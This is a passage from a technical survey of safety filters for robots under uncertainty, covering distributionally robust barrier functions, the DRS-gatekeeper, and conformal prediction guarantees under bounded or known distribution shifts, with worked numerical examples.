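The slack of the barrier inequality is its left-hand side minus its right-hand side, and a control input is acceptable if its slack is non-negative. *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (Long, Yi and colleagues, 2024) considers a robot that cannot compute the slack exactly, because there are errors in its estimate of its own position and in the distances it measures with a lidar, a laser range finder. The slack depends on the value of the barrier function h, its gradient and its rate of change as obstacles move, and all three are uncertain.

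Many methods would try to work out how errors in the robot's position affect the slack, which is hard when the equations are nonlinear. Long and colleagues instead combine lidar readings with many plausible positions from the robot's localisation software. Each combination gives one sample of the uncertain quantities. They place a 1-Wasserstein ambiguity set around these samples and replace the worst-case failure probability with the worst-case CVaR. The result is equivalent to a condition that closely resembles Chen and colleagues' exact test:

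average slack over the worst fraction α of samples ≥ (β/α) · max(1, |u|)

where |u| is the largest component of the control input. The required slack can increase with the input because the input multiplies any error in the gradient of h. The condition is convex in u, so the filter remains a small quadratic program. A robot can solve it at 50 Hz even if its lidar delivers new readings at only 10 Hz.

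For example, suppose the robot drives straight toward a stationary person 1.5 m away, with γ = 1 per second and a true h of 1.0 m. At speed v, the slack is h − v. Suppose also that the engineer has 100 samples of h and the five lowest average 0.9 m. Without an ambiguity set, CVaR at α = 0.05 limits the speed to 0.9 m/s. A radius of 0.01 raises the required average slack from 0 to 0.2, which lowers the speed limit to 0.7 m/s. If the engineer reduces α to 0.01, only the lowest sample counts, and the required slack rises to 1.0. If that sample is 0.85 m, the robot has to back away at 0.15 m/s, although it is 1 m outside the required distance.

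Long and colleagues tested the controller in simulation and on wheeled robots. Their theory has several restrictions. The dynamics must be control-affine, meaning the rate of change of the state is a linear function of the control input plus a term that does not depend on the input. The input must also affect the first derivative of h. A robot whose motors set its speed satisfies this when h is a distance, but a car whose pedal sets its acceleration does not. The uncertain quantities must enter the slack linearly. The rule for choosing the radius from the number of samples also assumes a light-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are very rare.

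Even when all this holds, the inequality can fail in two ways. The samples may be so unrepresentative that the true distribution lies outside the ambiguity set, or the slack may be negative even though the distribution lies inside it. If each risk is 5 per cent, the inequality holds with probability at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. This probability applies to a single moment, not to the whole trajectory.

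Chriat and Sun (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, compute the worst-case CVaR of the safety condition first and then use the result as the barrier function, instead of applying CVaR to the barrier inequality. The inequality then limits how quickly the tail risk may rise. They argue that this enforces the actual safety requirement, whereas applying CVaR to the inequality enforces a relaxed version. The drawback is that the filter needs the derivative of CVaR with respect to the robot's state, and CVaR is the solution of an optimisation problem. They obtain the derivative by differentiating the equations that characterise the optimum.

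Chriat and Sun's method also requires control-affine dynamics and noise that is a single bounded number added to the safety condition. For systems whose inputs set accelerations, such as quadcopters, they offer only an approximation. More seriously, their computed margin does not depend on the ambiguity set's radius. The exact worst-case formula contains a term λβ and is minimised over the multiplier λ, but they fix λ at 1 and omit that term. Their result is therefore not a proven upper bound on the worst case.

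Chriat and Sun simplify further in their simulations by setting the margin to the largest noise value in the sample. With this margin, a simulated car and quadcopter both stayed farther from obstacles than with an ordinary barrier filter. The paper shows their paths but reports no failure rates, so the results show that the filter is more cautious, but not that it achieves a stated probability of safety. Chriat and Sun leave the exact treatment of λ to future work.

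A companion paper, *Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty* (Chriat and Sun, 2023), uses a similar filter to correct the actions of a learned controller. The filter constrains the worst-case average of the slack instead of a probability or a tail. This requirement is much weaker because an inequality that holds on average can fail in half of all cases.

In *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025) work with quantiles directly because they think CVaR filters tend to be overcautious. They represent obstacles as polygons, which the robot avoids by staying on the outer side of at least one edge. The margin for each edge is a quantile of the disturbance in the direction perpendicular to that edge. The engineer can estimate these quantiles with any valid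 method, but without an ambiguity set the filter is only as reliable as the estimates. The method also requires that the disturbance not depend on the control input.

### The DRS-gatekeeper

The barrier methods above keep their calculations manageable by restricting how noise may enter the system. Cherenson and colleagues avoid most of these restrictions by simulating. Their filter, the DRS-gatekeeper (for distributionally robust stochastic), extends the gatekeeper design from one simulation per switching time to many. The noise may enter the equations of motion in any way, and it includes errors in the perceived positions and sizes of obstacles. At each time step, the filter does the following:

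1. It considers M candidate times for switching from the proposed controller to the backup policy.
2. For each candidate, it draws N noise sequences from the nominal distribution and simulates a run with each of them.
3. It gives each run a score H, which is the smallest clearance during the run or, if lower, a measure of how far inside the backup policy's safe region the run ends. A negative score means failure.
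4. It counts the runs whose score is at most Lβ, where β is the ambiguity radius and L is a constant explained below.
5. It converts this count into an upper bound on the failure probability and accepts the candidate if the bound is low enough.
6. It adopts the latest accepted switching time. If it accepts none, it keeps the one it chose before.

The simulations use only the nominal distribution, yet the guarantee covers every distribution in the ambiguity set. The threshold in step 4 makes this possible. L is a Lipschitz constant, which means that changing the noise sequence by a distance d changes the score by at most L·d. The ambiguity set uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, so for any distribution Q in the set there is a plan that pairs each noise sequence under Q with one under P̂ at most β away. Suppose a run under Q fails, so its score is below zero. The score of its partner under P̂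 can be higher by at most Lβ. Every failure under Q therefore has a partner under P̂ with a score of at most Lβ, which gives

max over Q of Q(H < 0) ≤ P̂(H ≤ Lβ)

The right-hand side requires no search over distributions. The filter counts a run as a failure if it comes within the margin Lβ of failing. In an experiment with a simulated racing car, Cherenson and colleagues used L = 2 and β = 0.25, so a run counted as a failure if the car came within half a metre of the edge of the track. This argument would not work for a 1-Wasserstein set, which allows a few runs to move much further than β.

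A second allowance covers the finite number of simulations. If k of N runs have scores below the threshold, k/N is only an estimate of the true probability. The filter therefore calculates the largest probability q for which k or fewer such runs would still occur with a probability of at least ρ. Choosing the best of M candidates increases the chance that one of them passes by luck, so ρ has to be small:

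ρ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M)

where δ is the tolerated probability of accepting an unsafe switching time. With δ = 0.1 and M = 50, ρ is about 0.2 per cent. Even if none of 1,000 simulated runs falls below the threshold, the upper bound is then 0.6 per cent.

The bound must account for failures of the backup policy. If α is the tolerated probability of failure and b is the probability that the backup policy eventually leaves its safe region, the filter accepts a candidate when q ≤ (α − b)/(1 − b). For α = 0.1 and b = 0.05, this limit is 5.3 per cent. With 1,000 simulations, the filter can accept a candidate if no more than about 33 runs (3.3 per cent) score below the threshold. More simulations would narrow the gap between these percentages, but would not compensate for a nominal distribution that is further than β from the true one.

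### How well it works in simulation

Cherenson and colleagues compared the filter with four alternatives on a simulated vehicle that had to steer round two circular obstacles. The vehicle travels at 9 to 20 m/s and cannot stop. One alternative was the robust barrier function of Long and colleagues. Another was Wasserstein tube MPC, a model predictive controller that surrounds its planned path with a tube wide enough for the uncertainty. The other two were backup filters: the original gatekeeper and statistical model predictive shielding, which considers switching only after one more time step. All five started from the same kind of simple steering controller. The tolerated failure probability was 10 per cent and the radius was 0.1. The results for 25 random starting states were as follows:

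| Method | Safe runs | Average time to goal | Average computation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier function | 16% | 6.15 s | 0.026 s |
| Wasserstein tube MPC | 28% | 5.08 s | 7.326 s |
| Statistical model predictive shielding | 4% | 9.60 s | 0.010 s |
| Original gatekeeper | 16% | 6.51 s | 0.015 s |
| DRS-gatekeeper | 96% | 7.51 s | 0.020 s |

The DRS-gatekeeper was safe in 24 of 25 runs, while the alternatives were safe in one to seven. Its computation fits within the simulation's 0.05 s time step, whereas tube MPC takes more than a hundred times that long. The average times to the goal include only successful runs, so the alternatives' averages are based on very few runs.

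Part of the gap comes from how the comparison counted failures. For the robust barrier function and tube MPC, it counted a run as unsafe if the solver found no control input that satisfied the constraints. This is a defect in a filter, particularly on a vehicle that cannot stop, but it is not a collision. The test was also a poor fit for these two methods. Tube MPC works only for linear systems, so it had to use a linearised model of the vehicle. The theory of Long and colleagues requires the control inputs to affect the first derivative of the vehicle's distance from an obstacle, but this vehicle's inputs, acceleration and turning rate, do not.

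The radius β was also certain to be large enough for the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution, because Cherenson and colleagues created the nominal noise by shifting each sample of the true noise by a distance of β in a random direction. An engineer with real recordings could not be certain of this. Twenty-five runs are too few to confirm the 10 per cent limit, because if the true failure rate were exactly 10 per cent, they would produce one failure or none about 27 per cent of the time. The experiment does show that simulating many runs with a stricter threshold works far better here than simulating one.

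With a tolerated failure probability of 5 per cent, the team also increased the radius from 0.01 to 0.5. The number of safe runs rose only from 23 to 24 out of 25, while the average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 10.1 s. Reducing the tolerated failure probability also made the vehicle slower and safer. The radius matched the actual shift in each test, so these results do not show what happens when the engineer chooses a radius that is too small.

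The racing-car experiment is more informative on that point, because its nominal distribution was wrong in ways that resemble ordinary modelling mistakes. It left out errors in the measured edge of the track, and it based the car's predicted deviations from its model on only the current control input, although the true deviations depended on the last five. Without the filter, the planner completed 76 per cent of 50 half-laps of the Barcelona circuit. With the filter and a radius of 0.25, it completed 92 per cent, and the average speed fell only from 52.5 to 51.6 m/s. When the nominal distribution was exact and the radius zero, the filter raised the completion rate only from 92 to 94 per cent.

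In a third experiment, an F-16 flew low through a narrow canyon in a flight simulator. Over 50 flights, the filter raised the proportion of safe flights from 40 to 88 per cent, with a tolerated failure probability of 5 per cent. The observed failure rate of 12 per cent is consistent with the theorem, which covers each decision of the filter separately and requires a backup policy with a proven failure rate. The backup policy here was an unverified, hand-designed controller that climbs out of the canyon. The guarantee also depends on L, which Cherenson and colleagues fixed at 50 for the whole flight. If the true value is higher anywhere along the canyon, the threshold there is too low.

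## What does a 95 per cent guarantee promise for one run or one situation?

If nothing changes between calibration and deployment, the conformal guarantee applies in full, and the engineer's margin of 0.30 m covers the next pedestrian's error with 95 per cent probability. This is a marginal guarantee, meaning that the probability is an average over everything random, including which 99 pedestrians the engineer recorded, who walks down the corridor next, and what that person is doing. But a robot uses one particular margin, meets particular people and makes many decisions on each journey, and any of these can make its coverage differ greatly from the average.

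### The luck of one calibration

The engineer calibrates once and may use the result for months, perhaps on a whole fleet. If the 99 recorded pedestrians were unusually predictable, the margin is too small for every robot on every day. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that how often this happens depends on the lower tail of the distribution of coverage over possible calibration sets.

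If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, that tail is easy to calculate. Each error's percentile among all possible errors is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the percentiles of the 99 calibration errors are 99 independent uniform random numbers. The margin's coverage is the 95th smallest of them, which, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution. Its mean is 95 per cent and its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points.

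Coverage falls below 90 per cent when at most four of the 99 recorded errors come from the largest 10 per cent of all possible errors. The binomial distribution gives this a probability of 2.5 per cent. Coverage is below 95 per cent, usually by a small amount, in about 44 per cent of calibrations. An engineer who wants more protection against an unlucky sample can take a larger error from the sorted list:

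| Rank of the error used | Margin | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 95% | Chance that it is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.30 m | 95% | 44% | 2.5% |
| 97th | 0.41 m | 97% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 98th | 0.55 m | 98% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 99th | 0.90 m | 99% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

Using the 98th smallest error, the engineer can be 96 per cent confident that the margin covers at least 95 per cent of later pedestrians. This calibration-conditional guarantee applies to the margin actually in use and has a separate confidence level. In this example, it requires nearly doubling the margin.

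A guarantee for a single calibration set also needs more data than a marginal guarantee. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a simple formula that requires about 600 recordings for 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence. His exact binomial condition requires only 59, with the largest recorded error as the margin. A marginal guarantee requires 19. With 999 recordings, the standard deviation of the coverage falls to 0.7 percentage points, so the two kinds of guarantee nearly agree. In control engineering, *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the inverse of the Beta distribution function to calculate how many calibration runs a chosen confidence level requires.

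Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that these results require independent draws, not just exchangeable ones. The shuffled pile of 100 recordings shows why. After the engineer draws 99, only one is left, and the margin either covers it or doesn't. Coverage is therefore 100 per cent for 95 per cent of the shuffles and zero for the rest. The marginal guarantee holds exactly, but no individual calibration set has 95 per cent coverage.

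### Coverage in a particular situation

Even a margin that covers exactly 95 per cent of pedestrians may cover some groups less often than others. Suppose 5 per cent of the people in the corridor are children, both in the recordings and afterwards. A margin that covers every adult and no child then covers 95 per cent of people. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients but for none under the age of 25.

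An engineer would prefer a margin that covers the error with 95 per cent probability in every situation, where a situation is everything the robot measures before it makes its prediction, such as the pedestrian's position, speed and height. Vovk proved, using ideas from Lei and Wasserman, that no method can do this for every possible distribution and still give useful margins. The idea of the proof is as follows:

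1. Choose any small region of situations that has a probability of one in a million. For example, it might contain people of a certain height who walk at almost exactly 1.31 m/s.
2. Imagine a second corridor that is identical to the first, except that people in this region can end up a kilometre from their predicted positions.
3. Ninety-nine recordings from the second corridor include such a person less than once in 10,000 calibrations. The data from the two corridors therefore almost always look alike, and the method computes the same margins from them.
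4. Since the method must also work in the second corridor, its margin for the region must usually be about a kilometre, even if the robot is in the first.

The region could be anywhere and the errors could be of any size, so with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the margin must be infinite in almost every situation. The only exceptions are situations that recur exactly, such as a door being open or closed, because the engineer can collect many recordings of each. To get a finite margin in any other situation, the engineer has to assume something about the distribution, for instance that errors change smoothly with pedestrians' speed.

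The marginal guarantee alone limits how many situations can have low coverage. In *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, Colombo (2026) applies Markov's inequality to the miscoverage in each situation. For any fraction δ, at least 1 − δ of situations, weighted by how often they occur, have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least 90 per cent of situations have coverage of 50 per cent or more. With δ = 0.05 the bound is zero, so the worst 5 per cent of situations may have no coverage.

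Colombo also derives a bound that improves when coverage varies little between situations. On four datasets, the estimated variance of coverage was between about 0.007 and 0.015. A variance of 0.01 would raise the minimum coverage guaranteed in 90 per cent of situations from 50 to 65 per cent. However, the variance has to be estimated from neighbouring cases, and the theorem assumes a known limit on the error of that estimate.

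A more modest aim is 95 per cent coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10 per cent of the population, however the subgroup is defined. Marginal coverage of 99.5 per cent achieves this, because even if all the failures (0.5 per cent of cases) fall in one such subgroup, they make up at most 5 per cent of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this for all distributions. In the corridor, 99.5 per cent coverage would take at least 199 recordings, and the margin would be far wider than most pedestrians need.

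### Calibration by group

Coverage within groups is practical if the engineer defines the groups in advance. Vovk's procedure sorts the calibration cases into groups, such as adults and children, and computes a separate margin from the errors in each. If all the cases are exchangeable, those within a group are too, so the usual rank argument gives 95 per cent coverage for each group. The robot then keeps a wider clearance from children without becoming more cautious around adults.

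Each group needs enough data of its own. With α = 0.05, that means at least 19 children. If only 5 per cent of pedestrians are children, 99 recordings will contain about five, so the children's margin is infinite and the robot must stop whenever it detects a child. The filter must also identify a person's group before it acts. It cannot use a special margin for people who are about to turn left unless it can observe some sign that they will.

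Groups may overlap, since a child can also be running. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing a slightly stricter margin for each group and using the largest one that applies. They show that this gives nearly optimal margins if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. If the collection can separate the recordings in every possible way, the engineer again has to demand a marginal coverage of about 99.5 per cent.

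Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured how uneven coverage can be in image recognition. They tested three families of vision-language models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the possible classes. Here, conformal prediction returns a list of plausible labels instead of a margin in metres. Coverage is the probability that the list contains the correct label, and the target was 90 per cent.

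Coverage was uneven even without a distribution shift. On photographs of 196 car models, CLIP reached its target of 90 per cent overall but covered only 18 per cent of the images in its worst class. With so many classes, chance alone can lower the worst class's coverage, so Sharma and Dutta simulated a predictor with exactly 90 per cent coverage in every class. Its worst class fell below 56 per cent in only 2.5 per cent of the simulations, so chance is unlikely to explain CLIP's 18 per cent.

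The problem was worse under a shift. When thresholds calibrated on ordinary photographs were applied to ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same 1,000 classes, overall coverage was still about 86 per cent for all three families. But the worst class had zero coverage, and 10 to 12 per cent of classes were below 70 per cent, a level that the simulated predictor's worst class rarely fell below. If a filter used such a model to recognise obstacles, its list of possibilities might never include one kind of obstacle, even with average coverage of 86 per cent. Sharma and Dutta measured only coverage, not accidents or other harm.

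The average stayed high because the lists contained the correct label for 97 to 99 per cent of the drawings that the model classified correctly, though for only 65 to 75 per cent of the rest. The classes with poor coverage were mostly those whose drawings the model often misclassified. The model's accuracy and confidence on photographs barely predicted which classes these would be, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.19.

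Sharma and Dutta then tried several remedies. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the worst-class coverage on photographs from about 20 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, but on the drawings it remained zero. Raising CLIP's overall target to 99.9 per cent brought coverage of its worst class on the drawings to only 31 per cent, and its lists contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 labels. Calibrating each class on labelled drawings raised the worst-class coverage to 75 per cent. At the target used for this calibration, a finite threshold needs at least nine labelled drawings per class, or 9,000 in total. With 15 per class, the worst-class coverage reached only about 53 per cent.

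### From single decisions to whole runs

Guarantees also weaken when a filter makes many decisions. If each of 1,000 steps is safe with probability 99.9 per cent, independently of the others, the whole run is safe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A filter that runs at 50 Hz takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds.

Real steps are rarely independent, so the per-step figure does not determine the share of runs that are safe. As many as 99.9 per cent may be safe if all the failures occur in the same few runs, but every run could contain a failure if none contains more than one. The union bound holds however the failures are distributed across runs, but for 1,000 steps and α = 0.05 it requires at least 19,999 calibration trajectories.

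Scoring each trajectory by its largest error avoids this problem within a run, but the problem recurs across runs. If a robot makes 20 independent journeys a day and the margin has a 95 per cent chance of covering each one, it has a 36 per cent chance of covering all 20. On average, one journey a day includes an error larger than the margin, though not necessarily a collision.

The DRS-gatekeeper, which simulates many runs before it decides how long to trust the proposed controller, shows how a guarantee for each decision can differ from the safety of a run. Cherenson and colleagues ran it from 25 random starting states with four levels of tolerated failure probability, an ambiguity radius of 0.01 and 1,000 simulations for each candidate switching time:

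| Tolerated failure probability | Safe and feasible runs | Average time to goal | Time under backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | never reached | 100% |
| 5% | 88% | 7.5 s | 22% |
| 10% | 80% | 7.4 s | 26% |
| 50% | 12% | 6.5 s | 32% |

At the three higher levels, 12, 20 and 88 per cent of runs failed, which is more than the tolerance might suggest. With only 25 runs, the first two differences could be chance. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, three or more runs would fail about 13 per cent of the time, and if it were 10 per cent, five or more would fail about 10 per cent of the time. If the true rate were 50 per cent, the probability of 22 or more failures would be below one in 10,000.

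These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers one decision at a time. When the filter accepts a switching time, it certifies a complete plan in which the vehicle follows the proposed controller until that time and the backup policy forever after. The vehicle rarely carries out that plan. After 0.05 s the filter looks for a new plan and postpones the switch if it can, and the new plan may again have a failure probability of up to 50 per cent. The vehicle can therefore take the tolerated risk several times in one run. If it did so three times, the proportion of safe runs would be 86, 73 and 12.5 per cent for tolerances of 5, 10 and 50 per cent, which is close to the observed values. The number three is an illustration chosen to fit the results, and the experiment did not measure it.

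Cherenson and colleagues also tested single decisions, the case the theorem covers. They had the filter choose a switching time 100 times in each of several settings and checked its choices against failure probabilities estimated from 10,000 long simulations. Between 94 and 100 per cent of the choices met the tolerance, above the guaranteed 90 per cent.

They note that a designer could guarantee the whole run by dividing the tolerated probabilities among all the decisions, but this would make the filter more cautious. A run of 7.5 s contains 150 decisions, so a tolerance of 5 per cent for the run leaves about 0.03 per cent for each. Even with a perfect backup policy and no stricter confidence level, the filter would need more than 25,000 simulations per candidate, all successful, instead of 1,000.

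The row for 1 per cent shows the effect of too few simulations. At this setting, half of the tolerated risk covered failures of the backup policy, which left a limit of about 0.5 per cent for the simulated runs. Even if all 1,000 simulations succeed, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.85 per cent, so the filter could never certify a plan. The vehicle stayed under its backup policy and never reached the goal. About 1,700 successful simulations would have been enough.

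### The cost of guarding against rare failures

Five failures in 100 runs may be tolerable for a robot that bumps gently into boxes, but not for a car. As *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, regulators often require very high coverage for high-impact events, while calibration sets tend to be small. A finite margin requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, and this requirement then becomes the main obstacle. For α = 10⁻⁶, that is 999,999 runs. If each run lasts one minute, a single robot would have to operate continuously for almost two years to record them.

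With a million runs, the margin is the largest error in the set, so one faulty recording can make it uselessly wide. The guarantee is also still marginal, so the engineer needs about three million runs to be 95 per cent confident that this particular margin has a miscoverage rate of at most one in a million. Calibrating separately for children to the same standard takes about three million runs with children, or about 60 million in total if only one run in 20 includes a child.

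An engineer with fewer runs can fit a curve to the largest recorded errors and extrapolate, but the margin then depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail, which conformal prediction was meant to avoid. Simulation can easily supply millions of runs, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator. An ambiguity set can allow for the difference between the simulator and reality, but even a 1-Wasserstein radius of 1 cm would require the worst millionth of runs to average 10 km from failure.

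## What remains of a conformal guarantee when the shift is bounded or known?

An engineer may be able to bound some shifts in advance, such as the gap between a simulator and reality or a change in who uses a corridor. These shifts break exchangeability, but a small change in the errors can lower coverage only slightly. An engineer who knows what has changed, or by how much at most, can also widen the margin to compensate.

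### Coverage without a correction

Suppose children make up 5 per cent of the people in the corridor on weekdays and 15 per cent on an open day. If the 0.30 m margin covers 97 per cent of adults' errors and 57 per cent of children's, overall coverage is 95 per cent on weekdays and 91 per cent on the open day.

An engineer without these figures can still bound the loss of coverage using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the event is that the new error stays within the margin, and coverage is its probability. If the weekday and open-day error distributions are 0.05 apart, coverage is at most 5 percentage points lower on the open day than on weekdays, so it is at least 90 per cent.

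This short argument requires all the recordings to come from one distribution and the new pedestrian to be independent of them. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, need neither assumption. They prove that, for any data,

loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the engineer gives to case i before seeing the data, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the list of all n + 1 errors before and after swapping case i with the new case. In ordinary conformal prediction every weight is 1, so the loss is at most about the average of these distances. If the cases are exchangeable, all the distances are zero and the guarantee is intact.

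For independent cases, dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the two errors. With d = 0.05, the bound allows a loss of 9.7 percentage points, about twice the loss allowed by the direct argument, but it also applies to recordings that drift over time or depend on one another.

The bound should use distances between errors, not between complete recordings. Winter and summer recordings may look almost entirely different because of people's coats, which would put their distance near 1 and make the bound worthless. If coats don't affect the prediction errors, the distance between the errors is zero.

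Unequal weights help when the engineer knows that some recordings are out of date. Suppose 50 of the 99 recordings were made before a change in the corridor and have errors at a distance of 0.1 from current ones, while the other 49 match current conditions. With equal weights, the bound allows a loss of 9.5 points. With a weight of 0.1 for each old recording, it allows 1.7 points. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) sets the corresponding margin at the smallest recorded error for which the errors up to that size carry at least 95 per cent of the total weight, where the total includes a weight of 1 for the new case.

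The margin is infinite if the recordings' weights add up to less than 1/α − 1, which is 19 here. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest giving recent data more weight. But if the latest recording has a weight of 0.95 and each earlier one has 5 per cent less weight than the one after it, the sum stays below 19 however many recordings there are.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on records of electricity use in Australia. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90 per cent target over a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. The bound could not have been used to predict this, because the distance between past and future data cannot be determined from past records alone.

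### Reweighting by a likelihood ratio

An engineer who knows how the mix of situations has changed can correct for it exactly. As Barber and colleagues explain, Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to do this under covariate shift, where only the mix of situations changes. The weight of a recording is the likelihood ratio r(x), which is the probability density of its situation x in deployment divided by the density in calibration. The margin is the smallest m for which

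(sum of r(xᵢ) over all cases with error Sᵢ ≤ m) / (r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ) + r(xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is a variant of the rank argument. Suppose the engineer has a list of all 100 cases but does not know which one is the new pedestrian. Under exchangeability, each is the new one with probability 1/100. After a covariate shift, a case whose situation has become three times as frequent is three times as likely to be the new one as a case whose situation is as frequent as before.

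*Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024) states the rule for any joint density. The probability that a case is the new one equals the joint density summed over the orderings that place that case last, divided by the joint density summed over all orderings. Under covariate shift, the probabilities of outcomes given situations are the same in every ordering, so they cancel, leaving only the likelihood ratios.

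Suppose the 99 weekday recordings include five children. On the open day, each child's recording has a weight of 3 and each adult's has a weight of 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. Of the four recorded errors above 0.30 m, suppose two, 0.41 and 0.90 m, belong to children. If the new pedestrian is an adult, the margin rises from 0.30 to 0.41 m. If the new pedestrian is a child, the new case also has a weight of 3, and the margin rises to 0.90 m. The guarantee is still marginal and does not apply to children separately.

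Reweighting cannot replace missing data. If children made up 1 per cent of people on weekdays and half of those on the open day, the ratio for a child would be 50. If one of the 99 recordings were of a child, a new child would carry a third of the total weight, so the margin would be infinite.

The method also fails in the corridor with the new café, where only the outcomes change. The situations stay the same, so all the likelihood ratios are 1 and the margin does not change. Barber and colleagues point out that weights based on wrongly estimated ratios may lose the exact guarantee even when no shift has occurred, whereas their fixed weights preserve it in that case.

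### A limit on the size of the shift

Often the engineer cannot say how the errors will change but can set a limit on the change. Cauchois and colleagues developed a correction for this case, which Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, use to monitor robots and aircraft. They measure the shift by an f-divergence, a general form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

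D(Q, P) = average of f(r) under P

where P is the calibration distribution, Q is the deployment distribution, and r is the ratio of an outcome's probability under Q to its probability under P. The function f is convex with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero if the distributions are the same. The ambiguity radius β limits this divergence.

Suppose a margin covers a fraction p of errors under P. Only two outcomes matter for coverage: the error stays within the margin or exceeds it. The lowest coverage z under any distribution in the set is therefore the smallest z that satisfies

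p · f(z/p) + (1 − p) · f((1 − z)/(1 − p)) ≤ β

We call this value g(p). The engineer finds the p for which g(p) equals the target 1 − α, makes a small correction for the finite sample, and uses p instead of 1 − α as the level of the margin.

The choice f(r) = |r − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, for which g(p) is simply p − β. The engineer adds β to the target and takes the error with rank

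k = ⌈(1 − α + β)(n + 1)⌉

With the 99 recorded pedestrians and α = 0.05, the margins are as follows:

| Largest shift in total variation | Rank of the error used | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th | 0.30 m |
| 0.01 | 96th | 0.34 m |
| 0.02 | 97th | 0.41 m |
| 0.03 | 98th | 0.55 m |
| 0.04 | 99th | 0.90 m |
| 0.05 | none | infinite |

Protecting against a shift of 0.04 triples the margin. At a limit of 0.05, which equals the tolerated miscoverage, the shift could make 5 per cent of errors arbitrarily large. No finite margin is then sure to reach the target of 95 per cent coverage, even with more recordings.

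Other divergences behave differently for large shifts. The chi-squared divergence, with f(r) = (r − 1)², gives

g(p) = p − √(β · p(1 − p))

With a chi-squared radius of 1 and a target of 95 per cent, the required level is about 99.8 per cent, so about 440 recordings are enough for a finite margin. The chi-squared divergence heavily penalises any large increase in the frequency of a rare outcome, so the set excludes distributions in which outcomes with negligible probability become common. However, an engineer will find it hard to say what a radius of 1 means for pedestrians.

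### Small displacements and arbitrary changes

An f-divergence ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If a sensor slips by 1 cm, every error may change slightly, and the total variation distance can be large even though widening the margin by 1 cm would be enough. In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) therefore allow every error to move by up to a small distance ε and a fraction ρ of the errors to change arbitrarily.

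More precisely, Q belongs to the ambiguity set if some way of pairing errors under P with errors under Q leaves at most a fraction ρ of pairs that differ by more than ε. If an error under P is at most m − ε, its partner under Q can exceed m only if the pair belongs to that fraction. This gives

coverage under Q with margin m ≥ coverage under P with margin m − ε, minus ρ

The engineer therefore raises the rank to allow for ρ and then adds ε:

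margin = S₍ₖ₎ + ε, where k = ⌈(1 − α + ρ)(n + 1)⌉

With α = 0.10 and n = 999, the ordinary margin is the 900th smallest error. For ρ = 0.05, it is the 950th smallest error plus ε. The 950th error covers an average of 95 per cent of errors under P, and subtracting 5 points for the arbitrary changes leaves the required 90 per cent. Aolaritei and colleagues also give a simpler, slightly more conservative formula that uses the 951st error instead. At ρ = 0.099, the margin is the largest recorded error plus ε, and once ρ reaches 0.10, no finite margin has a guarantee.

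Suppose the corridor has both earlier changes, a sensor 1 cm out of place and a café that moves 2 per cent of pedestrians by 0.5 m. With α = 0.05, the margin is the 97th error plus 1 cm, or 0.42 m. The margin would be the same if the café moved those pedestrians by 5 m. An ∞-Wasserstein set large enough to include the café's effect would give a margin of at least 0.80 m.

This construction connects conformal prediction to the ambiguity-set methods. It reduces to the ∞-Wasserstein set when ρ = 0 and to the total variation set when ε = 0. If a displacement of β in the data changes the score by at most Lβ, the engineer can set ε = Lβ. The DRS-gatekeeper makes the same allowance by counting near misses in its simulations as failures. The conformal rank already accounts for the finite number of recordings, so ε and ρ need to cover only the shift. In many Wasserstein methods, the radius must also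 cover the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it came from.

If an engineer knows only the average displacement of the errors, given by their 1-Wasserstein distance W, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction W/ε of them move by more than ε. For W = 1 cm, the best choice in the corridor is ε = 0.33 m with ρ = 0.03, which gives a margin of 0.88 m. This small average shift nearly triples the margin because the engineer does not know whether all the errors change slightly or a few change a lot.

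Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use the same distance to limit the change in coverage directly:

change in coverage ≤ √(2LW)

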